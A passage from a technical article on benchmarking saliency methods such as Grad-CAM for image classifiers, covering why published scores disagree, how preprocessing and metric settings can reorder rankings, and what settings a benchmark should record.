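An evaluator who has only the paper must try the unstated settings and see which combination comes closest to the published score. A close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because several combinations can produce one by chance. Five settings with two options each make 32 combinations. If their Average Drops were spread evenly between 30% and 70%, about four would land within 2.5 points of any published value in the middle of that range. A match is more convincing if the same combination also reproduces the Average Increase and the scores of two or three other methods.

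### Causes that have nothing to do with preprocessing

Programs called "Grad-CAM" don't all compute the same thing. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that set negative gradients to 0 before averaging them. If the gradients for a feature map are 2, 1, −2 and −3, the original formula gives the map a weight of −0.5, so it counts against the class. Setting the negative gradients to 0 first changes the weight to 0.75, so the map counts in favour of the class.

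This variant is nearly the same as Grad-CAM++, which also keeps only positive gradients but multiplies each one by a factor

α = 1 / (2 + S · g)

where g is the gradient and S is the sum of the feature map's values. On 10,000 images with VGG16, Lerma and Lucas found that S · g was usually small, so α was close to 1/2 nearly everywhere. A constant factor disappears when the code rescales the map. They also found a few enormous values of α, as low as −1,398,101, and conclude that the formula is numerically unstable. That should rarely matter in practice. If the feature map has no negative values, α can explode only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ sets those gradients to 0 anyway.

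A benchmark that used the positive-gradient variant as its Grad-CAM would show almost no gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. This could explain the small gaps in the Score-CAM paper and in Jung and Oh's, and would also explain why Jung and Oh's Grad-CAM differs from XGrad-CAM on ResNet-50. But it wouldn't explain the 42-point disagreement over XGrad-CAM on VGG-16. Jung and Oh also compared each method's weights with a set of reference weights on VGG-16 and found a cosine similarity of 0.489 for Grad-CAM and 0.385 for Grad-CAM++, so the two sets of weights weren't nearly identical. Determining which variant Jung and Oh used would require their code.

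A reproduced score can also differ from the published one because the saliency maps were computed at a different layer. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, looked for the layer at which each saliency method does best in the Pointing Game. Grad-CAM did best at the last stage of both VGG16 and ResNet-50. Plain gradients did best at the second of ResNet-50's four stages, and Guided Backprop did best at the third stage of ResNet-50 but at the input of VGG16. A paper that reports a score for "gradients" without naming the layer therefore omits a setting that can change the result.

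Retraining changes the maps as well. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, independently trained two Inception-v3 networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The two networks' maps differed considerably for all five saliency methods tested. Maps also differed between Inception-v3 and another architecture, DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM maps were the most similar across the two architectures, and SmoothGrad maps were among the least similar. This short study used one dataset and didn't measure how retraining affects Average Drop or the ranking of methods, but it shows that a team can follow a published training recipe, prepare every image correctly and still get different maps.

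Teams running benchmarks on ImageNet can use the same weights file, but "VGG-16" could mean either the Caffe or the PyTorch weights. Two teams can quickly check whether they have the same file by comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents).

### Copying published scores or rerunning every method

None of the four papers in the first table set out to reproduce another's figures, but the disagreement between them shows the risk of copying a published score. Suppose a new method gets an Average Drop of 35% on VGG-16. It beats Grad-CAM by 31 points if the Grad-CAM figure comes from Poppi and colleagues, but loses by 3 if it comes from Jung and Oh.

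However, copying a published score has advantages. The original researchers presumably knew how to run their own method, and a competitor has little incentive to tune it well. Copying also saves a lot of computation. For the full validation set, Score-CAM needs about 26 million masked runs on VGG-16, and RISE needs about 400 million.

Shared benchmark code is a good compromise because it specifies details that a short description leaves out. TorchRay, a library for saliency methods, includes code for the Pointing Game, and Rebuffi and colleagues used it for their evaluation. In this code, a saliency map scores a hit even if its highest point is up to 15 pixels outside the object, and the final score is the average of the per-class accuracies. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) describes the same score simply as the percentage of hits. Anyone who programmed it from that description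 could get a very different number. With 90 hits out of 100 in one class and 1 out of 2 in another, the percentage of hits is 89%, but the average over classes is 70%.

Jalwana and colleagues state that they generated the other methods' results with TorchRay. Their table has COCO scores for all of those methods except NormGrad. A rerun could presumably have filled the gap, so the NormGrad figures may have come from an earlier publication. A note beside each copied number would remove this uncertainty.

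Rerunning every method through one pipeline doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because some methods change the preprocessing themselves. CAMERAS, proposed by Jalwana and colleagues, enlarges the image in several steps to about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels and averages the feature maps and gradients across sizes. With ResNet-50 on COCO, it scores 69.9% in the Pointing Game, against 57.3% for Grad-CAM. Larger inputs also give Grad-CAM a finer grid, so part of the lead may come from the image size. Running Grad-CAM on the enlarged images would show how much of it does.

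For most papers, the best approach is probably to rerun the baselines that the main claim depends on, using the same images, weights and metric code as the new method, and to print the published scores next to the rerun ones. If a rerun score differs from the published one by more than sampling error, the author should say so and run the stage-by-stage comparison on at least one baseline. Copied scores are acceptable for methods that need a lot of compute, as long as the table marks them as copied. But a lead over a copied score shouldn't count as evidence unless at least one rerun baseline matches the score published for it in the same source.

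## Testing a ranking and documenting the preprocessing

Rerunning every baseline through the same code removes the differences between papers, but the resulting ranking covers only one crop, one replacement value and one masking order. Picard and colleagues found that changing the replacement value alone can reorder the methods in a Deletion test. Researchers should therefore test whether a benchmark's ranking holds under other reasonable settings, and record the settings they used in enough detail for another team to repeat the test.

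### A small grid, fixed in advance

The evaluator lists a few reasonable options for each uncertain setting, scores all the methods under every combination and compares the resulting orders. For Deletion on a ResNet-50, the grid could contain:

- a central crop of 224 pixels after resizing the short side to 256 or to 232
- black, the ImageNet mean colour or a blurred copy as the replacement
- steps of 224 or 448 pixels

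Testing all 12 combinations takes less than 12 times the work of testing one. The maps change only with the crop, so each method computes them twice. The curve for 448-pixel steps consists of every second point on the curve for 224-pixel steps, so it needs no extra runs. With five methods, two control maps and 1,000 images, the scoring takes about 9.4 million runs of the network. Computing Score-CAM's maps for the full validation set would take about 11 times as many, because Score-CAM runs the network once for each of the 2,048 feature maps in ResNet-50's last stage.

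The grid should contain only settings that have no single right answer. Colour order doesn't qualify, because a network trained on red-first images requires red-first input, and a ranking that no longer holds with the colours swapped shows only the effect of the swap. Resizing is a borderline case. The wrong filter or size is strictly a mismatch, but teams often use one by accident, so it's worth including if the evaluator also reports the network's accuracy with it.

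An evaluator who fixes the grid before seeing any scores, and publishes every cell, can't choose a flattering setting afterwards. If three methods are equally good and chance alone decides which comes first in each of nine independent settings, any given method has a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁹, or 97%, of winning at least once. Real settings aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but an author who tries several and reports the best one can easily find a win that is due to chance.

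### Comparing the orders

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of methods. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same method ahead and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n methods,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. The scores below are invented Deletion scores for five methods, so lower is better.

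| Method | Black | Rank | Mean colour | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.15 | 3 |
| B | 0.12 | 2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| C | 0.13 | 3 | 0.17 | 4 |
| D | 0.16 | 4 | 0.14 | 2 |
| E | 0.20 | 5 | 0.21 | 5 |

Five methods make ten pairs. The two rankings order three pairs differently: A and B, A and D, and C and D. So τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Spearman's correlation, which uses the differences between ranks, is 0.5 for the same table. The two measures aren't interchangeable, so a paper should name the one it used.

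With so few methods, τ is a coarse measure. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 29 have a τ of at least 0.4 with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about a quarter of the time. Only five of the 120 orders have a τ of at least 0.8.

τ also treats every pair alike, although readers mostly care about the top of the table. If a paper claims that A is the best method, the example refutes the claim for the mean colour, and a swap between the last two methods would not. The evaluator should therefore also report in how many cells the new method beats each baseline.

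Some swaps are due only to sampling error. To check, the evaluator can draw 1,000 images with replacement from the 1,000 in the test, recompute the ranking in each cell, and repeat many times. The per-image scores are already on disk, so the network doesn't have to run again. If A and B often change places across resamples within one cell, a swap between two cells is poor evidence that the setting matters.

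Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether 11 methods kept a consistent order across eight networks, treating each network as a block. In the follow-up test, two methods had to differ by 5.34 places in average rank, nearly half the scale, for the difference to be significant. Faithfulness Correlation compares the attribution given to random groups of pixels with the effect of changing those pixels. They found no consistent order under this measure (p = 0.57) and describe the metric as noise.

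The numbers support a narrower conclusion, that the metric may well separate methods on one network without ranking them in the same order on the next. The scores varied between images with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so an average over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.007. On the network MaxViT-S, SmoothGrad averaged −0.072 and Occlusion 0.047, a gap far too large to be sampling error. The way the maps were prepared may also have contributed to the low scores. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map, which removed the distinction between pixels that counted for the class and pixels that counted against it, but the metric compares the map with signed changes in the output.

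The cells of a preprocessing grid share the same network and images, so they are not independent blocks, and a Friedman test on them would be misleading. Printing all 12 rankings is more informative than a p-value.

### Controls, and a stable ranking that is wrong

Every cell should include a random map and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. If either beats a real method, then either the method is very poor or the metric scores something other than information about the network. Stassin and colleagues found that dummy maps can beat real methods on widely used metrics.

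The random map should come in two versions, one with independent random pixels and one with a random 7 × 7 grid enlarged to the size of the image. A Deletion test removes large connected patches when it uses a CAM map and scattered dots when it uses random pixels, so only the enlarged grid is a fair baseline for CAM methods. Tests that use Average Drop should also include a map that is 1 almost everywhere, like Fake-CAM.

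Controls can change how we interpret a score. Nishankar and colleagues point out that a random point scored 0.61 in the Pointing Game, higher than the 0.55 that Grad-CAM scored on the same images with the network EfficientViT-B2. Without that control, a reader might take 0.55 to mean that Grad-CAM had found the object in most images.

A ranking can also be stable and still reward the wrong method. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built a method that searches for the masks with the highest Insertion score. They compared it with a version that had to keep the network's internal activations close to their values on the original image. On 500 ImageNet images with VGG16, the unconstrained version led by 0.194 with a zero reference and by 0.260 with a blurred one, so testing both settings would have made it look like the robust winner.

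However, its maps consisted of scattered fragments. When Zhang and McMillan gave it a black canvas and an arbitrary target class, it produced masks that made the convolutional networks predict that class in at least 92.8% of attempts, although the canvas contained no evidence for any class.

For each image, they also found the feature maps whose removal at least halved the network's confidence on the original image, switched them off and ran Insertion again. On VGG16, the existing methods kept 34% to 42% of their Insertion scores, while the unconstrained method kept 79%. This method had therefore mostly raised its score through features that the original prediction didn't depend on. Switching off the same number of random feature maps hardly changed any method's score.

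This internal test can miss a faulty method. On the transformer DeiT-Small, a version of the test for image patches gave similar scores to the faulty unconstrained method (0.453) and two established methods (0.467 and 0.462). The black canvas did identify the faulty method, with 99.5% of attempts succeeding, so it is a useful extra control for any method that optimises masks.

### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

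Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far an evaluator could push a result by choosing among settings that the literature already accepts. They define two kinds of manipulation. In intra-manipulation, the evaluator looks for the settings that give one method its best score. In inter-manipulation, the evaluator wants that method to look good next to its competitors, and maximises

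F(chosen method) − Σ F(other methods)

where F is the evaluation score, with higher values being better.

The experiment used a score of the Deletion type, where lower is better, and compared LRP, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on masked inputs. The data were 1,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), 500 from PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and 100 from ImageNet. Wickstrøm and colleagues varied three settings:

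- the number of pixels per step: 14, 28 or 56 for the small images and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet
- the replacement: normal noise, uniform noise or Gaussian blur
- whether to normalise the map

This gives 18 combinations for each dataset. If map normalisation is a plain rescaling, it can't change the order of the pixels, so only nine of the combinations may differ. The base settings were the middle step size, uniform noise and no map normalisation.

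The clearest result comes from changing only the replacement on MNIST.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP moves from last place to first. Two of the three pairs change order, so τ is −0.33.

Inter-manipulation over all the settings had mixed success. The next table lists the best-scoring method on each dataset, first with the base settings and then with settings chosen to favour each method.

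| Dataset | Base | For LRP | For gradients | For KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradients | LRP | Gradients | Gradients |
| FashionMNIST | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Gradients | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients |

An evaluator could make any of the three methods rank first on the X-rays. Gradients always ranked first on FashionMNIST and ImageNet, although the gaps on ImageNet could be negligible. With the settings chosen for KernelSHAP, the three methods scored 74.21, 74.66 and 74.93 on ImageNet.

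Intra-manipulation lowered the scores by 66% to 82%. The paper's text gives the largest improvement as 130%, which can't be an ordinary percentage fall. Part of the improvement is only a change of scale. The scores are apparently sums over the steps, since a score of 25 can't be an average probability. Doubling the step size therefore halves the number of terms. On MNIST, the settings chosen for KernelSHAP reduced all three scores to 48% of their base values, which is about what larger steps alone would do. If all the best scores came from the largest steps, removing this factor of two leaves improvements of 33% to 64%. Dividing each score by the number of steps would remove the effect of scale.

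The study shows that, on some datasets, the choice between accepted metric settings can determine which method ranks first. It did not vary the resizing, crop or input normalisation, so whether preprocessing can have the same effect remains untested there.

### Averaging the ranks

As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator ranks the M methods from 0 (lowest score) to M − 1 (highest) under every combination of settings. The evaluator then divides each rank by M and averages each method's results over all the combinations, so a single convenient setting has little influence.

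Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41 (lower is better). Gradients also ranked last on ImageNet, even though they ranked first there in all four columns of the table above. They must have done badly under many of the other combinations, which a paper reporting only the base settings would not have shown.

However, LRP's lead over KernelSHAP is tiny, and KernelSHAP's rank had a standard deviation of 0.31. The paper gives 1 as the worst possible value, but with three methods the formula can't exceed 0.67, so the differences are larger relative to the scale than they look.

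Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation takes a lot of computation, that someone has to choose which settings count as reasonable, and that the ranks depend on which methods are included. The choice of methods can reverse a result. Suppose four methods are compared in three settings. A ranks first and B second in two of the settings, and B ranks first and A last in the third. Counting ranks from 0, B has the better average, at 0.67 against 1. If the other two methods are removed, A has the better average, at 0.33 against 0.67. Counting how often A beats B avoids this problem, because other methods can't affect the count. An average rank is a fair summary of a grid of results, as long as the paper also prints the grid.

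### What to record

Another team can repeat the test only if the benchmark records its settings as values. The term "ImageNet normalisation" is ambiguous, and "zero" is even more so. The following example record uses invented results for a benchmark of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients that reports Average Drop and Deletion.

| Entry | Illustrative value | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| File decoding | Pillow 11.1, converted to three channels | slightly different pixels, or grey files handled differently |
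| Colour order | red, green, blue | red and blue swapped |
| Resize | short side to 256, Pillow bilinear filter with antialiasing | squashed objects, or false patterns in fine texture |
| Crop | central 224 × 224, with the same conversion for object boxes | missing parts of objects, or boxes in the wrong place |
| Constants | division by 255, then means 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 and standard deviations 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 | washed-out or far too large inputs |
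| Weights | PyTorch ResNet-50, IMAGENET1K_V1, with the file's checksum | another network with the same name |
| Target class | class predicted on the intact image; logit for maps, probability for scores | true class in place of predicted class, or logits in place of probabilities |
| Map | Grad-CAM from the last stage, 7 × 7, enlarged bilinearly; Integrated Gradients with 200 steps | another layer, or shifted highlights |
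| Reference image | black image sent through the same pipeline: −2.118, −2.036, −1.804 | mean grey used as black |
| Map normalisation | negative values set to 0, then division by the maximum; all-zero maps kept | changed contrast, or images silently left out |
| Masking point | before input normalisation | fading to grey when the paper means black |
| Replacement value | 123.7, 116.3, 103.5 on the 0–255 scale, which is 0 after normalisation | black used as the mean colour |
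| Deletion steps | 224 pixels per step until none remain, average over all points | another curve, or an early stop |
| Image list | file with 2,000 image names and its checksum | a different sample |
| Software | PyTorch 2.6, Quantus 0.6, random seed 0 | changed defaults |
| Stored test | one photograph with its input tensor, both maps and masked tensors; class 281, confidence 0.8731, Grad-CAM drop 21.4%, Grad-CAM Deletion 0.118 | any difference between the description and the code |

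The stored test is the most valuable entry because the other entries describe what the authors believe their code does. If the code squashes its images but the paper describes a crop, only the stored tensor shows the discrepancy. A tensor of 3 × 224 × 224 values in the usual 32-bit format takes up only about 0.6 megabytes.

The authors should use a photograph they are allowed to redistribute, which rules out many benchmark images. They should also record a tolerance for each stored number, since graphics processors can round differently. A second test with a grey file or an all-zero map is worth adding.

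Nishankar and colleagues report a discrepancy that their written description doesn't resolve. They measured how much Grad-CAM's map on ViT-B/16 changed under small changes to the input. The pytorch-grad-cam library gave 1.94, and a minimal reimplementation gave 0.27. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer, yet the paper describes the same layer for both runs. The reimplementation was also run on 100 images rather than 1,000, so a few extreme images could be part of the cause. A stored map for one photograph would show immediately whether the two programs compute the same thing.

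### What existing proposals cover

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution methods. Zhang and McMillan describe a common protocol for all the methods in their tables, and Nishankar and colleagues report their own benchmark's set-up. The table shows how much of the record each covers.

| Entry | Sarpong and Commey | Zhang and McMillan, protocol | Nishankar and colleagues |
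|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, colour order | no | no | no |
| Resize and crop | no | resolution only | 224 × 224, no filter |
| Constants | no | no | yes |
| Weights | architecture and training data | no | library version, no exact weights |
| Target class | yes | yes | yes |
| Reference image for the method | yes | no | no |
| Map normalisation | yes | no | yes |
| Metric's replacement value | no | fixed within each comparison | no |
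| Image list | no | fixed list | fixed set of 1,000 |
| Library versions | no | no | yes |
| Random seed | yes | no | yes |
| Stored test tensor | no | no | no |

The gaps partly reflect different aims. Sarpong and Commey want a paper to define the quantity its maps measure, so their checklist includes items that the record above lacks, such as the method's mathematical guarantees, its known failure modes and the result of a test with randomised weights or labels. They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

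Their worked example for images shows why the missing entries matter. It reports an Insertion score of 0.74 and a sensitivity of 0.18 within a radius of 0.02 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, using a reference blurred by 30 pixels. Without knowing how the images were resized, a reader can't tell how strong that blur is relative to the object. The radius is ambiguous too. If it limits the change in each pixel, 0.02 is about five grey levels on images scaled from 0 to 1 and about one level after ImageNet normalisation.

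Zhang and McMillan's protocol only has to make the comparisons within each table fair, so it's enough to give every method the same images, target, resolution, steps and reference. They warn that Insertion and Deletion scores change with preprocessing. A team that wants to add a method to the table later would need the exact preprocessing constants and resizing procedure, either from a fuller description or the released code.

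The description of the black-canvas test states that the canvas is black before input normalisation, while the replacement is a zero tensor after normalisation. It also states that the two are different, a point many papers leave vague.

Nishankar and colleagues give the most detail of the three about input preparation. Their most important omissions are the replacement value and the reference for Integrated Gradients, since both can change a ranking. Their code and per-image results could fill these gaps. In the abstract they describe the code as available, but in a footnote they promise it on acceptance.

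The Quantus toolkit provides shared code for the metrics, but it works on arrays that the user has already prepared, so naming the toolkit doesn't show how the user decoded, resized or normalised the photographs. Users also change its settings, so these need recording too. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, used 20 random groups of pixels per image for Faithfulness Correlation instead of the default 100. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest building an open database of benchmark results with Quantus and a similar toolkit, OpenXAI. This database would be much more useful if each result came with a full record of the preprocessing.

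### One standard pipeline or several

A single standard pipeline would make every paper's scores directly comparable, stop anyone from picking a favourable setting after seeing the results, and require only one run per method. The published scores for Grad-CAM differ so widely that even an arbitrary standard would be an improvement in some ways.

The main objection to using one set of constants for every network is that networks are trained on differently prepared images. Nishankar and colleagues used the same constants for all eight networks, which keeps the input identical but could put any network trained with other constants at a disadvantage. A difference in preprocessing would then appear in the benchmark as a difference between architectures. Running each network with both the shared constants and those from its own training would show whether this affects the results.

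A standard can avoid the problem by requiring each network to use the preprocessing that matches its weights, rather than setting the same numbers for every network. The metric can still be the same for all networks if the standard defines it in terms of the photograph. Black should mean 0 on the 0–255 scale, whatever number a pipeline converts that to. The step size should be a percentage of the image's pixels, because 224 pixels are 0.45% of a 224 × 224 input but only 0.25% of a 299 × 299 one.

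This rule determines how to prepare the input, because the correct choice follows from the training procedure. The replacement value and the masking order have no correct choice, so the rule doesn't determine them. A standard that prescribed black as the replacement value would make scores comparable, but they would all be unreliable for dark objects. Researchers would also start to tune their methods to the standard, which the search for high Insertion scores shows is possible.

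The best compromise is probably for every paper to use the same main setting and a small grid of settings around it. The main setting makes papers comparable, and the grid shows whether the ranking depends on that setting. A team that can't run all 12 cells could run two, one with black as the replacement and one with the mean colour, since neither needs new maps. If the new method wins in only one of them, the paper should name that setting wherever it claims the win, including in the abstract.
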